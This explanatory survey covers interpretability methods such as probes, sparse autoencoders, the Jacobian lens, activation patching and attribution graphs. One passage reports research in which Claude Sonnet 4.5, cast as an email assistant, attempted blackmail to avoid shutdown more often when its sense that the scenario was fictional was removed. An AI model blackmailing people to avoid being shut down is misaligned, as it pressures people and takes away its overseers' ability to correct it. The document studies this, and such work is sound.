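Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a driving model encodes the colour of a traffic light. Researchers can train a probe to predict the colour from the model's activations, or train a sparse autoencoder and look for a feature that responds to the colour. If the model is a language model, they can also translate its activations into words. Probes, like behavioural tests, can only detect properties that somebody has thought to test for. The other methods can reveal unexpected properties, but their results are harder to check.

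### Probes and control tasks

To build a linear probe for the traffic light, a researcher runs the driving model on a few thousand images and records the activations *h* of one layer for each image. People label the images "red" or "green". The researcher sets some of them aside and uses the rest to fit the weights *w* and the offset *b* of a score, *w*·*h* + *b*, whose sign gives the predicted colour. The probe's accuracy is the share of the set-aside images that it classifies correctly. The researcher needs to compare this accuracy with a baseline, because a probe that always answers "red" will score 80 per cent if 80 per cent of the lights are red.

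A probe can also be a small neural network with a hidden layer, which can detect properties that the model encodes non-linearly. But a powerful probe may compute a property itself instead of reading it from the model's representation. For example, a large enough network can learn to find the colour of the light from an image's raw pixels, even though the pixels are not a learned representation. More generally, Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input.

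They proposed the control task as a safeguard and tried it on ELMo, a language model of the time. Their probes had to assign each word in a sentence one of 45 grammatical tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "walk" might count as an adverb in every sentence. Knowing grammar doesn't help with random tags, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses the same word to explain the worry that, on the real task, a probe could simply memorise that "walk" is a verb and ignore its role in the sentence.

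Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two accuracies selectivity. The table gives their results in per cent.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes score almost the same on the real tags. Results on the random tags show that the largest probe can memorise almost the whole vocabulary, so its 97.3 per cent on the real tags is poor evidence of what ELMo represents. In a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with 1,000 hidden neurons did slightly better on the random version (93.0) than on the real one (92.3). Dropout, the most popular way of constraining probes, did not reliably help.

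Selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent the tags better. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy on the real tags than its second (97.2 against 96.6), but the second layer gave better selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). One explanation is that a probe can identify the word more easily from the first layer, which makes it easier to memorise each word's tag.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't look much like language, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in a control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probed model had random weights. The control score therefore depends on the representation as well as on the probe, so selectivity is only a rough check, though it takes little work. An inspector could give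 every junction in a set of recordings a random colour and use that colour as the label for all the images taken there. If the traffic-light probe can learn those labels too, it may be recognising junctions.

If a probe is accurate on new data and selective, the layer contains the property in a form that a simple calculation can extract, but the model may not use the property. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tests this difference with training sets in which every sentence has, for example, the same tense. Tense can't help a model to tell the classes apart in such a set, so if a probe can still recover it, the model encodes something that its task did not require. A failed probe doesn't prove that the property is absent, because the model may encode it in a form that the probe can't extract.

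### Dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders

Dictionary learning needs no labels. It writes the assumption behind superposition, a few active features out of a list longer than the number of neurons, as

*z* ≈ *Dx*,

where *z* is the list of activations for one input. Each column of the grid *D*, the dictionary, is the direction of one feature, and each entry of *x* is the strength of one feature in this input. Most entries of *x* should be zero.

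Because there are more features than neurons, many different lists *x* give the same *z*. Suppose a layer has two neurons, the dictionary contains the three directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is *z* = (1.2, 1.6). This activation could be 1.2 of the first direction plus 1.6 of the second, 2 of the third alone, or a mixture of all three, such as 0.6 of the first, 0.8 of the second and 1 of the third. The activation alone doesn't determine which explanation is right. Under the assumption of sparsity, the preferred explanation is the third direction alone, because it uses only one feature.

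Counting non-zero entries is awkward for training, which relies on small, smooth improvements. Researchers therefore often penalise the sum of the strengths, and look for the *D* and *x* that minimise

‖*z* − *Dx*‖² + *λ*(|*x*₁| + |*x*₂| + …),

added up over a large collection of activations. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, and *λ* sets the price of using features. Every direction has to have length 1, or training could make the strengths look small by stretching the directions. In the example, using the first two directions costs 1.2 + 1.6 = 2.8 units of strength and using the third costs 2. With an amount *t* of the third direction and the remainder from the other two, the total is 2.8 − 0.4*t*, so it falls steadily until *t* reaches 2. The penalty also distorts the answer a little. If *λ* is 0.2, the minimum lies at a strength of 1.9, and the reconstruction falls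 slightly short of the true activation.

Solving this problem separately for every activation is slow. A sparse autoencoder learns to estimate *x* in one step, using an encoder that computes *x* = ReLU(*Ez* + *b*). A decoder then computes the reconstruction *Dx*. Training adjusts *E*, *b* and *D* together to reduce the objective over millions of recorded activations. The encoder has to learn when to give a feature a strength of zero. If its weights for the first feature are (1, −0.75) and the offset is zero, that feature gets a strength of 1 for the activation (1, 0). For (1.2, 1.6) it gets 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, so the third feature can account for that activation instead. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the few largest entries of *x*. Barez and colleagues point out that these methods build on sparse coding research going back at least to the 1990s.

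The sparsity assumption can also be wrong. Suppose (1, 0) stands for a red light and (0, 1) for a pedestrian, and both are present. The method will still report a single feature. If lights and pedestrians often appear together in roughly this proportion, training favors giving the combination its own dictionary entry. An inspector might then find "red light with pedestrian" and miss part of what the model encodes about red lights. A second training run might also produce a different list of features. Still, a dictionary feature that responds to red lights shows that the activations contain a recurring component that occurs with red lights and helps reconstruct those activations.

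### How a feature gets its name

After training, the columns of *D* are unlabelled lists of numbers. To name feature 4,017, for example, a researcher runs many inputs through the model and looks at those that activate the feature most strongly. If the top 20 images all show red traffic lights, "red light" is the obvious label. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) notes that this labelling step can be difficult and that either a person or a model may do it.

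Dictionaries can contain many thousands of features, too many for people to read through, so language models now do much of the labeling. One model reads the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and proposes a label. Another model uses only the label to predict how strongly the feature will respond to new inputs, and the label is scored by the accuracy of these predictions. An AI agent can do more of the work by choosing or writing new inputs, measuring the feature's response and revising the label.

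The top examples show only the strongest responses. A feature that responds strongly to red traffic lights might also respond moderately to brake lights or red shop signs, so a good test includes images to which the feature should not respond. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) warns that a label that performs well may fail when the data change. Labels based on recordings from one city would therefore need checking against recordings from another.

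Researchers still use sparse autoencoders, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) include work on a new variety. But Anthropic also acknowledged in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, that the outputs of such tools "don't speak for themselves". This is the main reason researchers try to translate activations directly into words.

### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

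A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of activations for each token. Each layer updates this list. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a fixed grid of numbers, *W*<sub>U</sub>, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same final step to the activations of an earlier layer, which gives a ranking of tokens partway through the model's computation.

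This works only if a direction means the same thing in the middle of the network as at the end, which is roughly true in late layers and less so in early ones. The tuned lens is meant to correct for the difference by fitting a linear map for each layer to match the model's final output as closely as possible. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) found that the tuned lens tends to show the final answer early and miss the intermediate steps. That makes sense, because the map learns to predict whatever usually follows from an activation, including the results of computations the model has not yet done.

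Their own method, the Jacobian lens, measures cause and effect. Imagine adding a tiny amount to one activation in layer ℓ and recording how much every activation in the final layer changes, at the same position and all later ones. The grid of these rates of change is called the Jacobian. The team, which works at Anthropic, averaged it over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = E[∂*h*<sub>final,*t*′</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>ℓ,*t*</sub>], with *t*′ ≥ *t*.

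Here *t* is the position of the change and *t*′ is the position of the effect. To read an activation, the lens multiplies it by *J*<sub>ℓ</sub>, rescales the result and applies *W*<sub>U</sub> as usual. If *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the identity matrix, this is the same as the logit lens. Averaging over many prompts removes effects specific to one context, so the lens shows the words that the activation generally makes more likely, either immediately or later in the text.

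### Intermediate steps that never reach the output

Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens gave "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The team then measured how far the activations lay along the "spider" and "ant" directions and swapped the two values, leaving everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated step like this, the swap produced the answer that matched the substituted concept in 70 per cent of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

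Exchanging the animals took effect earlier in the model than exchanging the numbers, by a median of about 17 per cent. If exchanging the animals had worked because the "spider" direction already contained some of "8", both exchanges should have taken effect at the same depth. The lens can also show the order of the steps. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens ranked 21 first, then 42 some layers later, and 49 only near the end.

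The team calls the part of the activations that a few lens directions can express the J-space. It typically holds about 25 active directions at once and accounts for no more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations, but it affects the model's answers much more than its size suggests. The researchers built a probe direction for each hidden step by averaging the activations for prompts that implied the step and subtracting the general average. They then split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part made up only 10 to 15 per cent of the direction's variance, but exchanging it changed the answer on 61 per cent of 90 prompts. Exchanging the remainder changed the answer on 28 per cent, and on only 6 per cent when the team held the J-space fixed. Most of what a probe direction contains may therefore have little to do with the answer.

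Other information affected the output without going through the J-space. In one experiment, the team gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another experiment, the model broke lines of text at the right width while the lens showed no numbers. Numbers did appear when the question required a count. An inspector who doesn't see a piece of information through the lens therefore can't conclude that the model lacks it. Well-practised behaviour seems especially likely to escape notice.

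Removing the ten strongest lens directions at each position gave similar results. The heaviest form of this removal cut accuracy to near zero on questions with a hidden step but hardly affected accuracy on sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

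The paper compares the J-space to the "global workspace" of neuroscience, a small store of information that many processes in the brain can use, but its result about intermediate steps doesn't depend on the comparison. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of invited reviews, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache call the finding a landmark. They helped develop global workspace theory, and they also list several differences from the brain, including the lack of sustained recurrent activity. The paper takes no position on whether language models have experiences, and *J-Space*, an article that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the work doesn't show whether they do.

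Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core findings on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 short prompts to build the lens. He is convinced that models store intermediate steps in something like a working memory and that the lens gives partial access to it, but he expects many false positives and recommends the lens mainly as a source of hypotheses. He is less persuaded by an experiment in which Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model read the emails. When the original researchers removed the directions for such words, blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. Nanda points out that the removal may simply stop the model from writing that the scenario is a test, and that leaving this out would itself affect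 what the model writes next.

The lens also has technical limits. It identifies only concepts that fit in a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate entries. It lists concepts such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related. In roughly the first third of the network, its output is mostly noise. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses the single-token limit by scoring whole phrases against an activation, and tests whether the ranking changes when an activation from a different text replaces the original.

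When the Jacobian lens ranks a word at the top, the activation tends, on average over many contexts, to make the model more likely to write that word. In the exchange experiments, the corresponding direction also affected particular answers. Neither kind of lens can be applied directly to a driving model that outputs only a path, because such a model has no vocabulary to map the activations onto.

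### Descriptions in whole sentences

Some researchers train a second language model to describe activations in ordinary prose. One approach is to train it to answer questions about activations, using texts for which the answers are known. This limits the training to cases where researchers already have some idea of what the activation contains. The natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoids this limit by training on reconstruction error, much as a sparse autoencoder does.

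The method has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser takes an activation *h* and writes a description of it. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces an estimate *ĥ*. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the squared error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², and rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a small error. The score is the fraction of variance in the activations that the reconstructions explain, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect reconstruction.

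This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two parts could in principle develop a code that people can't read. The team therefore first trained them on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the preceding text, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from readable language. Training on the summaries alone brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the full training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

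Researchers can test a description by editing it. After Opus 4.6 read the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", the description suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The team changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, along with related words, and reconstructed activations from both versions. They then added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activations. The new ending appeared about half the time, sometimes in rather garbled lines. In another case, an early version of the model answered an English prompt in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it treated the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated answers.

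But the descriptions also contain invented details. For a text about a historical dynasty, the verbaliser might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right even when the details were wrong, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.

A good reconstruction score doesn't rule out such errors. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a version whose verbaliser received activations from 12 positions in a row. Its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. Its reconstruction score was about 0.8, but a reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, reached 0.64. A verbaliser could therefore get much of its score by quoting the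 input, although the study's other evaluations suggested that this was not yet a major problem.

A high score shows that the description as a whole preserves much of the information in the activation, but it is weak evidence that any single sentence in the description is true. An inspector who read in such a description that a model had detected a red light would still have to check the claim another way, for example with a selective probe.

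## How do they test whether the model uses what they found?

A model can encode a property without using it. For example, one layer of a driving model might encode a red light as *r* and a car ahead as *c*, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent, and the next layer might compute a brake score of 3*c*. Cars queue at red lights, so the score is usually high when the light is red. A probe reads *r* perfectly. But if a researcher takes a scene with both and changes *r* from 1 to 0, the score stays at 3, while setting *c* to 0 instead lowers it to 0, so this model would not brake at a red light on an empty road.

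Researchers test this with a causal intervention, which means changing an activation and measuring what happens to the output. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, complained that their colleagues too often skipped this step and assumed that a striking property of a neuron mattered to the network's behaviour.

The intervention has to change one property and leave the other alone. If *r* and *c* were equal in every recording, a probe that gave each a weight of one half would also read *r* perfectly. Removing everything along that probe's direction turns the activation (1, 1) into (0, 0). The brake score then drops to 0, and the researcher wrongly attributes the drop to the red light. To avoid this, the recordings need to include some red lights with no car in front.

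### Removing an activation or replacing it

The simplest intervention is ablation, in which researchers overwrite an activation, often with zero, and see how the model's output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that zero has no special meaning for most activations. They consider the average over a data set slightly more principled. But the average may not make sense either. If *c* averages 0.4, replacing it with that average gives a brake score of 1.2, as if two-fifths of a car were ahead. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for analysing models that score other models' answers, warns that zero ablation in particular pushes a network into states that never occur in normal use.

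Ablation also removes all the information an activation carries. When a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", its activations encode the language of the sentence, that it concerns a location, and the landmark. Losing any of these can make the answer wrong, so researchers can't tell from a wrong answer which one the ablated component carried.

Activation patching is more precise, because it replaces an activation with one from another input. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs of the model. In the clean run, the input is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the researcher saves the activations. In the corrupted run, the input is "The Colosseum is in". The patched run repeats the corrupted run, but with one component's activation copied from the clean run. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards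 "Paris", the component carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

To measure the movement, researchers usually take the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome", before the model turns the scores into probabilities. Calling this difference *D*, the patching effect is

(*D*<sub>patched</sub> − *D*<sub>corrupted</sub>) / (*D*<sub>clean</sub> − *D*<sub>corrupted</sub>).

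An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. For example, if *D* is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, the effect is 3/6, or one half. The researcher then repeats the patched run for each component of interest.

The second input determines what the experiment can find. Copying activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence locates the parts that encode the language, while copying from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that deal with the landmark. Parts that respond identically to both inputs show no effect, even if the model couldn't answer without them. For example, Heimersheim and Nanda explain that swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a sentence about which country each leads will not reveal a component that only registers "the answer is a country".

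The way researchers corrupt the input can also change the result. Some add random noise to the activations for the key words instead of using a second sentence. Experiments with noise had suggested that GPT-2 XL, an older language model, recalls facts mainly in layers around the sixteenth. Zhang and Nanda found that the peak around those layers was two to five times as high with noise as with a substituted landmark, where it was hardly noticeable. They suspect that noise breaks the model's normal mechanisms, and they recommend substitution. *From Approximation to Emergence* also suggests repeating the experiment on a new family of prompts and patching some unrelated activations as a control.

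### Necessary and sufficient components

Researchers can patch in either direction, and the two directions can give quite different results. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run, called noising, tests whether the original activation was necessary for the behaviour. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run, called denoising, tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

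Suppose a driving model brakes only if a light is red *and* applies to the car's own lane. Both conditions hold in the clean scene, and neither holds in the corrupted one. Removing either property from the clean scene (noising) stops the braking, so this test reveals both properties. Copying only one property into the corrupted scene (denoising) doesn't make the model brake, because the other is still missing, so denoising them one at a time reveals neither.

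Now suppose the model brakes for a red light *or* a pedestrian, and the clean scene has both. Removing one changes nothing, because the other is enough to make the model brake. A researcher who only removed things one at a time would conclude the model uses neither. Restoring either one in an empty scene makes the model brake, so denoising finds both.

Real language models contain such redundancy. GPT-2 small can complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary", partly because some of its attention heads (components that copy information from one word's position to another) copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When researchers ablate one of these heads, a backup head that previously did little takes over some of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70 per cent of the loss. The remaining 30 per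 cent is usually still detectable, but the ablation makes the ablated head look much less important than it is.

"Sufficient" also has a narrow meaning here. In a circuit they invented to complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an early attention head passes "Nobel" forward and a later neuron combines it with "Peace". Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize" because its clean activation already includes the head's work, so the neuron counts as sufficient even though it normally depends on the head. Researchers trace such connections with path patching, which limits a change to its effect on one chosen component downstream.

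A related method, steering, adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model runs. In the braking example, adding 1 to *c* on an empty road raises the score from 0 to 3. Steering shows that a direction can change the output, but if the amount added has to be far larger than any the model produces by itself, the change is poor evidence that the model normally relies on that direction.

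### Estimating effects with gradients

Exact patching is slow. Testing 1,000 components on 1,000 prompts takes a million patched runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects for one prompt from a single backward pass, the same calculation that training uses to work out how each number inside the model affects the error. If *F* is the output score, *a* the current value of an activation and *a*′ the value to be copied in, the estimate is

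(*a*′ − *a*) × ∂*F*/∂*a*.

This assumes that the output keeps changing at its initial rate. Suppose the braking force is 2*c*, up to a maximum of 1. With a car ahead, *c* is 1 and the force is at its maximum, so a tiny decrease in *c* has no effect and the estimate is 0. But setting *c* to 0 removes all the braking. *AtP* (2024) describes such misses in attention layers, as well as cases where large positive and negative effects cancel out, and proposes a fix for each. Another remedy is to average the gradient over several points between the two values, as *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) does with a baseline value of zero. In the braking example, the gradient is 2 over half the range and 0 over the other half, so the average is about 1 and the estimate is about −1, which is correct.

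The plain estimates can be inaccurate. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that they accounted for only 27 per cent of the variation in the exact effects and tended to be about twice as large. They were still more useful for finding circuits than an earlier automated method.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, propose measuring a few effects exactly and using them to correct the estimates of the others. They noticed that the errors in these estimates have a pattern. In a small test on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80 per cent of the error, and on a single prompt the estimates for many components were wrong in the same direction. Their method measures a small sample of components exactly, adds the median error to the estimates for the rest, and uses the remaining computing time to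 check the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, a model with about nine billion parameters, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with using the same computing time only to check the largest estimates. They also tested it on a model with 32 billion parameters. As they point out, accurate estimates for single components don't show that a whole circuit works as described, since components can behave differently when researchers change many at once.

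### A network explained from input to output

The best-known example of a nearly complete explanation concerns a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network, similar in design to a language model and with 512 neurons, to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 20, the answer is 7. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It quickly memorised these but still failed on the rest. Its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed jump known as grokking.

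The network had learned to add by rotation. Picture a clock face with 113 positions, on which the number *a* is an angle. Adding *b* means turning further by the angle for *b*, and the remainder takes care of itself because a full turn leads back to the start. The network uses five such clocks that run at different speeds. For the clock with frequency *k*, it multiplies each number by *w*<sub>k</sub> = 2π*k*/113 to get an angle, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. It then combines the two numbers with a school formula,

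cos(*w*<sub>k</sub>(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*w*<sub>k</sub>*a*) cos(*w*<sub>k</sub>*b*) − sin(*w*<sub>k</sub>*a*) sin(*w*<sub>k</sub>*b*),

and a similar one for the sine. Finally, it gives every possible answer *n* a score made up of the terms cos(*w*<sub>k</sub>(*a* + *b* − *n*)), added over the five frequencies. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *n* is the right answer.

With only one clock, the right answer would barely stand out from some wrong ones. For 100 + 20, the clock with frequency 14 gives the right answer, 7, a value of 1, but it gives 15 a value of 0.998. The clock with frequency 35 also gives 7 a value of 1, but it gives 15 a value of −0.990. Wrong answers with values close to 7's on one clock have much lower values on another, so 7 has the highest sum.

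Nanda and colleagues found the clocks by noticing that the weights and activations rose and fell in regular waves. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula built from the sines and cosines of a single frequency. These patterns could be a by-product of something else, so the researchers replaced or removed parts of the computation and measured the loss, which is the measure of error that training reduces. Guessing at random among 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.7.

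| Change to the network | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the parts of the neurons' activity that the algorithm needs | 0.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions for the sines and cosines of the five frequencies | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

Removing the ten directions left the network worse than random guessing, so they are necessary. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, so they are also sufficient. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss sharply, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Few explanations of a neural network have passed tests this strict. Testing was easier here because the full list of inputs is short enough to check, whereas the situations that can arise in traffic could never all be checked.

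The same measurements on copies of the model saved during training showed that the clocks formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the model still did very badly on new pairs. But the analysis took a lot of manual work, and Nanda and colleagues say that larger models, with more circuits and harder tasks, will need automated methods.

Researchers also need the right mathematics to recognize what a network is doing. Networks that learn to multiply in this remainder arithmetic had seemed to use a mess of frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that the mess came from analyzing them with waves suited to addition. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of one well-chosen number *g*, and *g*<sup>x</sup> × *g*<sup>y</sup> = *g*<sup>x+y</sup>, so multiplying numbers amounts to adding exponents. With the numbers ordered by exponent, the representation used only a few frequencies,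 and the network turned out to be using clocks again. An explanation of one network may not apply to others, even on the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews work in which different training settings led networks to different mechanisms for addition.

### Attribution graphs in large models

Nobody has explained a large language model this completely. The most ambitious attempt is the attribution graph, which traces how a model arrived at a particular word. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024.

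The method starts with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer's activations, whereas a transcoder reproduces what the layer's neurons compute from their input, using a few active features at a time. In the cross-layer version, a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), which applies circuit tracing to probes, explains that separate transcoders for each layer would tend to learn the same feature repeatedly, cluttering the graph. For Haiku, the team used 30 million features.

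Replacing the neurons with the features gives a replacement model that is easier to read than the original but only approximates it. In tests on a smaller model, using prompts chosen to exclude easy ones, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original 50 per cent of the time. For a single prompt, the team therefore adds error terms that make up the difference exactly, and copies the attention pattern, which determines the positions that each word draws information from. The strength of an arrow in the graph from one feature to another is the first feature's activation times the weight of the connection between them. The complete graph can have millions of arrows, so a program prunes it, typically removing about nine-tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains.

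Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The researchers tested this in Haiku itself by suppressing the Dallas features, which weakened the Texas features and led the model to name other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a memorised association alongside the two-step route.

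In another experiment, Haiku wrote the second line of a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model started the second line. The researchers suppressed both and activated a feature for "green", testing one position at a time. The last word of the line changed only when they did this at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

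These experiments matter more than the graphs because the replacement model could reach the same answer through different steps than the original. Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of ablating the first. One layer after a change, the replacement model and the original responded fairly similarly, but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

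Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is difficult to quantify. They also say that the published cases are a selection of successes, and that even these capture only a small part of what the model does. When asked which of three years the Second World War ended in, Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traces the answer to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but it doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right. That step depends on attention patterns, which the method copies without explaining. Ameisen and colleagues had to look outside the graph to find features that mark the correct answer. For a request to write malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes over the scrambled words were error terms. Lindsey and colleagues would count finding nothing wrong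 with a model through this method as only very modest evidence that the model was safe.

Other groups have since taken up the method. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes a free software library for building the graphs and running the interventions, tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI, Google DeepMind and Decode. In the Jacobian-lens experiments of 2026, exchanging a single hidden concept usually changed the answer as predicted. But the researchers chose prompts with an unstated step and tested only that step, without trying to explain the rest of the computation, so their success rate can't be compared directly with the one-quarter rate for attribution graphs.

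## How far can the findings be trusted?

An explanation can look right even if it has nothing to do with the model. Suppose a carmaker shows an inspector a photograph of a junction with the traffic light highlighted, and says this region made the driving model brake. The inspector will probably believe it, because a human driver would have looked at the light. But a program that highlights any small bright object would produce the same picture even if the model had learned nothing.

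### Heat maps from ruined networks

Researchers call the methods behind such pictures saliency methods. Many of them calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several of these methods on Inception v3, a network trained to classify photographs. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, one block of layers after another, starting at the output end, and redrew the heat maps after each step. Everything the network has learned is in its weights, so a map that explains the network should change when they are replaced.

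The maps from Guided Backpropagation and a related method, Guided GradCAM, stayed the same however much of the network the team damaged. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed this test because their maps changed. In a second test, the team shuffled the labels of a training set of handwritten digits and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. The network did no better than chance on new images, but Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the strokes of a zero as evidence for the network's answer. The failing maps looked very much like the output of an edge detector, a program that needs no training and outlines the objects in an image.

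Some methods gave a mixed result that is easy to miss by eye. One method multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. A black background pixel has the value 0, so the product is 0 whatever the gradient is, and the digit's shape appears in the map even if the gradients are meaningless. With photographs, a bird was still recognisable in these maps after the team had randomised several blocks. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the answer, stopped matching the originals almost as soon as the top layers were random. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that only two of the tested methods fully passed.

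According to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), another group later disputed the test itself, arguing that its result depends on the images. They built scenes from several objects or parts of objects so that the maps of different models could differ more, and Guided Backpropagation passed that version. Its failure on the original test is therefore less clear-cut than it first seemed. But people had been judging these maps largely by how sensible they looked, and both groups agree in practice that this isn't enough. Running the same method on an untrained copy of the driving model is an easy check.

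### Readable features from untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made copies with random weights similar in magnitude to the trained ones. They trained autoencoders on the activations of every version. A language model then labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and judged, from the label alone, whether the marked parts of a text were where the feature had responded.

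For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores fell almost to chance when the team fed the model fresh random noise in place of each word, so the features did reflect something, but not necessarily anything the model had learned.

The text is a likely source of the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a random network. Most words are rare, so a list with one entry for each possible word is nearly all zeros at any position in the text, and a sparse autoencoder is designed to find this kind of structure. A random network scrambles the list without destroying it, so the autoencoder can still recover a feature for a word such as "Tuesday", and the label "Tuesday" will predict that feature's responses very well. Heap and colleagues offer this as one hypothesis; another is that random layers create or amplify such structure themselves.

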